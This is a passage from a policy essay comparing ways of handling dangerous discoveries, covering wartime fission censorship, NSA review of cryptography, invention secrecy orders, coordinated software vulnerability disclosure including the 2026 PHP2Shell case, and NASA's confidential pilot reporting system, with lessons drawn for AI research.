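By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a way to organise the secrecy. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he had a place in a division of its National Research Council, where he argued for censorship. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it closer to June. The council created a committee on publications, with Breit in charge of uranium, and he immediately wrote to the editors of scientific journals.

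Under Breit's plan, fission papers went to his committee before publication. The committee mailed each paper to other physicists for comment, then cleared it as harmless or withheld it. A limited number of researchers could still read withheld papers. Breit promised authors credit and expected to publish everything eventually, with the original date on each paper and an acknowledgement of its author's public spirit. For example, Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in December 1940 and submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details remained unpublished until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

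Within a few weeks Breit had complete control over what American journals printed about fission, without government help. His plan closely resembled the one Joliot had turned down. Szilard had also offered authors a dated record and private circulation, so these features cannot explain why only Breit succeeded. The war probably mattered most. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, and German troops had since defeated the French army. Breit also had the backing of a national institution, which Szilard had lacked, and he needed only a few editors to agree rather than every laboratory in four countries.

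### What the silence gave away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and they were being considered for a Stalin Prize. A referee advised against the award because foreign scientists had shown no interest. Early in 1942 Flerov checked the American and British journals himself and found nothing about fission. Fermi, Szilard, Teller and other leading physicists had stopped publishing.

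He concluded that the United States had made nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin that it was essential "not to lose any time in building the uranium bomb." That October, Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project. The historian David Holloway's account of this appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980), from a congressional inquiry into official secrecy.

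Flerov is the best example of Nick Bostrom's warning that suppressing an idea can advertise it. But he learned from the missing papers only that a bomb was worth attempting, and nothing about plutonium or carbon. Soviet spies in the American and Canadian projects would probably have alerted Moscow eventually. Breit's censorship was also public. The National Academy of Sciences announced a wider version covering all American scientific journals, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice.

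A steady supply of harmless fission papers might have hidden the gap. But someone would have had to judge which papers were harmless, and McMillan and Abelson had shown that good physicists could easily get this wrong.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptographers had a similar argument in peacetime, but theirs was with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government agency that deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. Few people outside government had studied codes seriously until the 1970s, when university researchers made several major advances. One was public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key.

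In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had scheduled a symposium on the new work, to warn that the speakers and the institute could be prosecuted under arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to be an NSA employee. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

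George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had a more direct encounter with the NSA. His university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented, and in April 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone except federal agents how the device worked. The Patent Office did not say why it had issued the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

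After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in open publications. Middle managers had made the decision and nobody above them had checked it. Inman introduced a review by senior staff, but he thought critics had treated the agency unfairly. He said an academic who had simply published the same work would never have received an order.

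Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order on an inexpensive voice scrambler at about the same time. This time the senior reviewers disagreed about whether the device merited secrecy, and Inman imposed the order himself. He told the journal *Science* that in cases of doubt "we should err on the side of national security." The government lifted that order too, in October.

The NSA also had some influence over research money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American basic research, had been sending the NSA cryptography proposals for comment since 1977. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a theoretical computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his project, which the NSA wanted to fund instead. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, partly because he feared losing it if the agency tried to classify his work and he refused. The NSF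 eventually gave him a grant, on condition that he report any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing it.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

Inman wanted a compromise, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a study group to find one. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory review but decided against it, partly because researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. The members had no security clearances and did not feel able to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, so they accepted the need as a working assumption.

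In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which cryptographers would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with requests for any changes, cuts or delays, explaining its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. If the appeal failed, the author and the journal could still publish the paper unchanged.

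Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed compulsory powers.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in two (4%). According to Wallerstein, the authors and the agency resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, though he does not say what they changed. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so cryptographers evidently submitted a substantial share of their work. But the cryptographers most likely to upset the NSA may have been the least willing to take part.

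The NSA had reservations. The journal and the agency reviewed a paper at the same time, so the agency feared that a "blockbuster," a paper with a radical breakthrough, could slip through. It expected this risk to grow as private companies hired more cryptographers.

The scheme later faded, though it is not clear exactly when or why. It probably suited a small field better than a large one. In 1982 a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, could reach an informal understanding with a single agency. A company engineer who joined the field ten years later had taken no part in it and might gain nothing from honouring it. The NSA's habits cannot have helped. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the agency treated almost any publication as undesirable and told authors, in effect, "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why." The committee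 warned that this could exhaust the authors' goodwill.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Davida's order came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. The Patent Office screens applications and refers sensitive ones to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor then cannot receive a patent or describe the invention publicly. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

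The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, using Patent Office figures, counted 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The latest count, 6,543, comes from a *Your patent sucks* video by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), who didn't name his source. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, agencies imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81, or about one for every eight imposed.

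Most orders cover work that the government paid for or took part in. Private inventors, whom officials call "John Does," received 76 of those 674 orders (11%), including 25 in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024. Hansen puts the number for 2025 at 18 and says he has never seen an order in more than 25 years of practice. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) considers these orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. The government has not published its criteria, so inventors cannot easily predict whether they will receive an order.

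Inventors have had little success challenging patent secrecy orders. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. Inventors can claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years. Orders can also remain in force after the need for secrecy has ended. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the order on its patent application remained until 1975. By 1980 the NSA had cut its list to seven orders, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

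### Ideas that are secret from the start

An inventor can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, but there is no similar way to avoid the Atomic Energy Act. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in late 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details, which brought them into conflict with the War Department. Congress was then debating how to control nuclear knowledge. The first draft of the bill favoured the free exchange of basic science, but legislators became more cautious after learning of Soviet spying.

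The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the government has decided to release it. People call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because officials do not have to classify it first. On the government's reading, a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home may not share it.

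The government tested this doctrine in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret." Morland had worked from public sources. The Justice Department argued that even his own original ideas were Restricted Data, and Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In September, before any higher court ruled, someone else published similar information and the government dropped the case. Warren had found the law neither too vague nor too broad, but his decision never became final, so the case did not settle whether the doctrine is constitutional.

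Foreign governments probably learned more from the lawsuit than they would have from the article. Officials normally refuse to confirm or deny anything the public writes about nuclear weapons, but the defence secretary, Harold Brown, said in a public sworn statement that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit also left the magazine with legal costs of about $250,000.

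Experts who disagreed with the government also took a risk. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that officials had released secrets in the case, and the government classified their letter for almost a year. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote three statements for the court, and his employer investigated his handling of classified information. A congressman asked Eric Fygi, an Energy Department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law had become more important than the law itself. Fygi said this "may very well be true."

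### What the researcher gives up

A researcher who consults a secret agency may get better technical advice than anyone else can offer. The NSA knew which codes the United States relied on and which foreign codes it could read, so it could tell an author whether a theoretical result threatened a real system. An author whose manuscript had drawn no objection would also have had a good answer to a threat like Meyer's. But the reviewers often could not share their reasoning, so an author might receive a verdict on one paper and learn nothing that would help with the next.

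What the author gave up in return depended a great deal on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who judged the danger | Could the author publish anyway? | Could the author ask other experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee | Other physicists | In law, yes, but the journals had agreed to wait | Yes, among those allowed to read the paper |
| Voluntary NSA review | The NSA | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy order on an invention | A defence agency | No | Only with the government's permission |
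| Restricted Data | The Energy Department | Not unless the department released the information | Only people cleared to see it |

For an author under a secrecy order, losing the right to consult others may be worse than losing the right to publish. If the agency has made a mistake, as it did with Davida, the author needs outside experts to show that the material is already public, but describing the invention to them could be a crime.

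Research can stop even if nobody forbids it. The Atomic Energy Act does not prohibit simply possessing Restricted Data, so a lone theorist could in principle continue the work. But anyone who needed a laboratory, a grant or a colleague would have to describe the work to someone. An AI developer with a new training method would face the same problem, since testing it properly usually takes a team and a lot of computing power.

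A researcher may also lose options by becoming worried. In April 1982 President Reagan signed an order that covered federal research grant holders, among others. If they believed their own result required classification, they had to protect it as the order prescribed. A grant holder could therefore acquire a legal duty by thinking carefully about a result, while a colleague who gave it less thought would not.

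### Can an agency advise on knowledge it wants?

The NSA's two jobs conflicted. A stronger public code would help American banks and companies keep their data safe, but it would also help foreign governments hide from the NSA. The agency could therefore give slanted advice without acting in bad faith. Suppose a paper has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of damage to intelligence gathering and would bring the public 20 units of benefit. The expected damage is 10, so an adviser who weighed both sides equally would recommend publication. An agency that gave the public's benefit a quarter of its proper weight would count it as 5 and recommend silence, even with the same estimate of the risk.

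Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, thought the NSA had the balance wrong even on national security grounds. He argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak codes because it used more computers than any other country. He cited an estimate by the writer David Kahn that the agency could read only 4% of the messages it intercepted. Outsiders could not check that figure, and the NSA could not discuss it openly, so neither side could settle the argument in public.

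The Data Encryption Standard, a code for unclassified government computers, shows why suspicion was hard to dispel. The NSA persuaded IBM, which developed the code, that a shorter key would be sufficient. Each binary digit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. A Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, and the agency certified the code as free of mathematical weaknesses. The advice about the key may have been sincere, but a shorter key also suited an agency that breaks codes, and IBM's customers could not tell how much that had influenced the advice.

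Some of the record favours the agency and shows that it wasn't trying to suppress everything. Inman's senior reviewers overturned the order against Davida, the NSA rescinded 62 old secrecy orders in a single year, and it objected to only two of the first 46 papers that cryptographers sent in. But the cryptographers could ignore its objections, and they would soon have stopped sending papers if it had objected too often. Inman did have the power to compel the Seattle engineers, and he chose secrecy when his own experts disagreed about their case.

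A government can probably give useful advice on knowledge it wants for itself if researchers are free to reject the advice and ask someone else, but it is much harder to trust as the only adviser. The same conflict of interest arises when intelligence agencies keep software flaws for their own use, and arose again in 2026 when AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography. The study group's appeal panel was a sensible response, since the NSA would have appointed only two of its five members. Wallerstein mentions no appeals, so the panel may never have had to tell the agency it was wrong.

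## How do vulnerability coordinators turn a private discovery into a fix?

People who find software flaws generally expect to publish, unlike the cryptographers who sent manuscripts to the NSA to find out whether they should. They argue mostly about how long to give somebody to repair the software first. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw before the public learns of it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes about 30 years of this practice, which EU law now requires of software makers.

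The first coordinator grew out of an emergency. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet by exploiting flaws in common Unix programs and guessing weak passwords. Morris seems to have wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself so often that it slowed infected machines until they were useless. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected.

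A friend of Morris posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that few people received it in time. Researchers at several universities soon worked out repairs, but many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, and their administrators did not know whom to telephone. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University so that people would know whom to call. CERT/CC soon began taking reports of flaws that nobody had exploited yet.

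### How a report moves through CERT/CC

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in code that twelve companies build into home routers. CERT/CC prefers finders to contact the companies first, but this researcher can identify only three of them, and one of those has not replied. The researcher fills in a form on CERT/CC's website, describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and who already knows about it.

An analyst decides whether the flaw looks real, how serious it is and whether it needs a coordinator. CERT/CC turns some reports away, especially if a single responsive company could fix the problem. If it takes the case, it opens a private online discussion with the researcher and the companies' security staff. It gives the companies the researcher's name unless the researcher objects. Each company checks its own products. Some find their products unaffected, and others may point to a supplier that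 nobody had thought of.

Everyone in the discussion then observes an embargo while the companies write and test their patches. The flaw also gets an identifier from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that people know they are discussing the same one. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the patches are ready. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Its notice lists the affected companies and usually credits the finder.

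A report to CERT/CC starts a process that normally ends in publication. The researcher gets a good deal of expert advice during that process, but it suits someone who wants a flaw fixed better than someone who is unsure whether the finding should ever become public.

CERT/CC sells no software, which helps it act as a neutral party, although the US government pays for much of its work. In 2014 researchers at its parent institute, working with Defense Department money, found a way to identify some users of the Tor network. The FBI subpoenaed the results and used them in a criminal case, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. Nobody had submitted those results to CERT/CC in confidence, but researchers may reasonably wonder whether a court could also demand confidential reports from the institute.

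### Why finders want a deadline

In its early years, CERT/CC had no fixed deadline and generally waited for the software company to release a patch. Finders complained that some companies never did. In the 1990s, many finders posted full details of flaws on the Bugtraq mailing list, where attackers could read them too. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in 2000.

A company has to pay for a patch straight away, while its customers suffer most of the harm from a flaw that stays secret. If delay has no consequences for the company, a manager may well put the patch behind the next product. A deadline creates consequences, because customers will learn about the flaw on a known date. It also spares the finder from having to threaten the company or decide every week whether to keep waiting.

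Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gives a company 90 days to patch a flaw before publishing the technical details. If the patch comes out in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The 90-day limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline falls. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare, but it also hints to attackers where to look.

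Companies seem to respond to the pressure of deadlines. By Google's figures, they took an average of about 80 days to fix Project Zero's findings in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. Other things changed in those years, and companies probably work harder on a report from Google than on one from a stranger. Deadlines can also hurt users. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft complained that Google had put principle ahead of customers. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies with a patch on the way.

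### Meltdown and Spectre: seven months and a small circle

In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in how modern processors save time by predicting what they will have to do next. An attacker could exploit wrong predictions to read protected data, including passwords. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, independently found some of the same flaws. The flaws became known as Meltdown and Spectre, and together they affected most of the world's computers and phones.

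Repairs required new versions of operating systems and changes from the chip companies. A few large firms, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, learned of the problem early, and Google extended its deadline until 9 January 2018. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system found out when the public did. Intel had told some Chinese customers, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, but not the US government's computer emergency team.

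CERT/CC did not know about the flaw in advance either, because the companies had coordinated without it. The best-known coordinator in the field therefore had only hours to assess one of the most complicated flaws ever found. Its first public notice advised people to replace their processors, which hardly anyone could do, and it soon changed the advice to installing updates.

The embargo failed partly because Linux developers work in public. They had to post their fix without explaining it, and outsiders noticed that a large change that would slow many computers was being adopted unusually fast. On 26 December, an AMD engineer hinted at the reason in a public comment. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and outsiders began to reproduce the attack. The companies disclosed the flaw on 3 January, six days earlier than planned.

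It is hard to say how many more people they should have told. Suppose each organisation in the circle has an independent 1% chance of leaking. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A coordinator must therefore either leave some defenders unprepared or accept that the secret will probably leak. The coordinators of the 2026 PHP repair chose to tell a much larger group.

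### PHP2Shell: nearly 100 companies and a leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how, in 2024, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at a specific moment. Nobody could show that an attacker could exploit this, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback. PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation called "a structural failure."

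At that stage no outside finder was holding the team to a deadline. Then Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted AI security models. On 11 August Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair became the Foundation's top security priority, and the patches came out 71 days later. They fixed two related flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. A deadline in 2024 might have forced a decision sooner, but the working attack probably did more to focus the team's attention.

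The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how the team worked with distributors such as Debian and Red Hat and helped prepare fixes for versions PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and the security company Wiz contacted large cloud hosts the team did not know. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on sites that were slow to update. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said close to 100 vendors were involved.

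News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that a Hacker News user posted the flaws' secret identifiers and said the flaws let attackers take over servers. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the video kept circulating after Calif deleted it and sped up other people's attempts to build their own attacks.

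Then Chainguard, one of the companies in the group, broke the embargo. It distributes ready-to-run software, and it published repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports three reasons from the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. He said that Chainguard had found the flaw itself on 16 October by giving an AI model a basic prompt, after a hint that something was coming. He also said that much about the flaw was already public, and that other security companies in the group had confirmed that attackers were using it.

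Adermann replied that those companies had reported only attempts to probe and exploit it. Barnes sides with Adermann, because someone is always probing and no embargo could survive if that were enough to end it. Later evidence somewhat supports Lorenc. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before disclosure, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). Some attackers may therefore have had a head start, but Chainguard's early release also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. This is an unusually clear case of the unilateralist's curse, since any of nearly 100 companies could end the secrecy for all of them.

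In the remaining hours, the EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready to patch immediately, and the EU team suggested disconnecting systems that could not be patched. Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the patches. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project was preparing a repair in November. Volker Dusch, who coordinated communications for the Foundation, considered that flaw minor by comparison, and a setting recommended in the first warning already blocked it.

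The known harm was fairly small. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October. A second security company, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls, most attacked on 23 and 24 October, after the patches were out. Dream attributed the attacks to a Chinese group that had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, the attackers only left themselves a way back in. They went further with the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and they probably still had access to its network.

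In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026), who had expected mass hacking, credits coordination with helping to prevent it but adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. It is difficult to tell how much each factor contributed. The attacks may also continue for years. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched.

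### What safe harbour covers

Finders who examine other people's software can break computer crime laws, copyright law or the product's terms of use. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow certain rules, such as leaving customers' data alone and allowing time for a fix. Cattell and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure also helps finders demonstrate good faith. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research.

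These promises have gaps. A company can speak only for itself, so the researcher with the router flaw would need a promise from each of twelve companies. The Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a private lawsuit. In 2021 Germany's Christian Democratic Union filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann, a researcher who had reported that the party's campaign app exposed personal data. The party apologised and withdrew the complaint, but the Chaos Computer Club, the country's best-known hackers' association, said it would report no more flaws to the party.

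Employees have the least protection, because a safe harbour does not release them from their own contracts. In 2005 Michael Lynn, an employee of Internet Security Systems, planned to show a conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers through a flaw that Cisco had already patched. His employer and Cisco agreed to cancel the talk, but Lynn resigned and gave it anyway. Both companies sued him, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the material again. An engineer at an AI company who describes an unpublished result to an outsider is in much the same position.

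### When the recipient would rather use the flaw

An intelligence agency that learns of a software flaw can tell the manufacturer or use it to spy. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in 2017. Agencies bring newly discovered flaws to a board with members from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce. The board weighs the value of the flaw to spies and police against the danger to everyone who uses the software. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The rules exempt flaws that researchers report for prompt disclosure, which should reassure a finder who goes to the government for help. They also exempt some flaws that the government receives under agreements with companies or foreign partners.

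In 2025 the government released its first public figures. In fiscal 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had previously considered and kept secret. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it disclosed most of the flaws it knew about or very few.

The best-known retained flaw was in Microsoft Windows. The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it and reportedly used the tool for more than five years. The agency apparently warned Microsoft only after realising that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting at least 81 hospital trusts and similar bodies in England. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed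 in June and caused damage the White House estimated at $10 billion.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry began to spread, so the NSA's secrecy was not the only cause of the infections. But if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, most of the infected computers would probably have been patched long before criminals had the tool to exploit it.

China gives the state a much larger role. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products there have had to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Few companies can produce a patch in two days, so the state usually learns about a flaw before it is fixed.

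An early case showed finders what the government expected. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used free software, and reported it privately to the foundation that maintains the software, as is normal under coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

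There is some evidence that the rule helps Chinese hackers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule had probably contributed. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares its reports with bodies that work with China's main civilian intelligence service. Neither study could connect a particular attack to a compulsory report, and Chinese groups had been getting better at finding flaws anyway. Still, a foreign company with an office in China now has to consider who will read the reports it files there.

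### More flaws than people to fix them

The system has also had funding trouble. The whole industry relies on the CVE catalogue, but in April 2025 its only major funder was the US government, and MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, warned that the government contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Several members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to look for other funding, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database that May. CVE was still issuing identifiers when the PHP flaws needed them.

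AI tools have multiplied the number of reports. Lorenc says Chainguard had been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. The team is made up of volunteers and a few developers paid by the Foundation. AI can help them sort reports, but people still make the decisions and work on the patches.

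Faster discovery also weakens embargoes, because other people are more likely to find the flaw before the deadline. If independent finders turn up at random, once every m days on average, the chance that at least one appears within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Average time between independent discoveries | Chance of one within 45 days | Chance of one within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12% | 22% |
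| 90 days | 39% | 63% |
| 30 days | 78% | 95% |

Nobody knows the right value of m for most software, and it surely differs much between an obscure program and PHP. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day, and Chainguard needed one evening once it knew where to look. A 90-day embargo on a flaw like that mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. But shorter deadlines would put more pressure on maintainers who already have too many reports. More paid maintainers would help with both problems, and Whittaker notes that large technology companies contribute little to the free software they use.

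Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that, until it broke down, the PHP effort was in some ways a model of how AI companies and security researchers can work together. OpenAI's programme found the problem and helped deliver the fix. AI developers who only send reports leave the harder work of fixing the problem to somebody else.

### What coordination depends on

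All of this assumes that somebody can repair the flaw. Waiting to publish is worthwhile because a patch will make the secret less dangerous, so the finder and the company share a goal even when they disagree about the date. This assumption held less well for Meltdown and Spectre, because the faults were in the processors themselves and software could only work around them, often by slowing computers down.

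Someone also has to be responsible for the repair. PHP had a foundation with paid developers, but versions older than 8.2 no longer receive patches. VirusTotal, a service that analyses security threats, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) were using versions that were no longer supported. A coordinator can warn the owners of those machines, if it can find them, but has no supplier to press for a patch.

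Finally, other people must be able to check the finding. Calif settled the argument about PHP with a small working attack that the security team could run for itself. The same test exposed false alarms, as Dusch found that several supposed attacks shared on social media worked only against a specially altered copy of PHP. Cattell and colleagues explain that AI models rarely allow such a clear test because developers expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer may prove little. A company can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, after which nobody outside can reproduce the problem.

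A deadline loses most of its purpose if nobody can repair the danger. CERT/CC's 45 days are useful because companies can use them to write patches. Someone who finds a result that has no patch can still agree to wait, but would need some other reason to believe the world will be safer afterward.

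## What makes people trust a confidential channel enough to use it?

A coordinator can only help with the flaws that people bring to it, and anyone who advises researchers in confidence has the same limit. Researchers may stay away because they think their employer will find out, or because they doubt they will get a useful answer. American aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they wanted pilots to admit mistakes that nobody else had noticed.

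### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

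The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. But the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, a notice from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's view that these powers "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program." The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. According to NASA, the FAA agreed to pay for the system and provide incentives for reporting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

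A pilot who uses the system writes an account of what happened and puts a name and telephone number on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and air traffic controllers, read the report and may call to ask questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of who filed the report. Before adding the account to a public database, they remove or generalize dates, flight numbers and anything else that might identify the pilot. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. NASA says it has never exposed the identity of anyone who filed a report.

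The pilot also gets some legal protection. GAJSC (2026), a safety group for private and light aviation, reminds pilots that the FAA may not use the report itself to discipline anyone. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the name attached.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake another way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days and have no other violation in the previous five years. The stamped strip, which only the pilot has, proves when the report was filed.

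NASA received an average of 11,000 safety reports a month in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). Pilots evidently trust the system enough to use it, but the total probably overstates their trust, because filing is free and can also protect a pilot from a fine. A fall in reports would be hard to interpret too. When reports to a separate programme for charter operators dropped in 2025, the foundation that runs it suggested that safety might have improved or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN thought lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving many reports.

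NASA's reporting system for pilots is weaker evidence for a consultation channel. Pilots report something that has already happened, and they usually know what it was. They don't ask NASA what to do next, and NASA doesn't advise them. Their reports are also easy to disguise, because thousands of pilots stray from their assigned altitude each year and one such account looks much like another. But an unusual AI result might point to a single laboratory even with every name removed.

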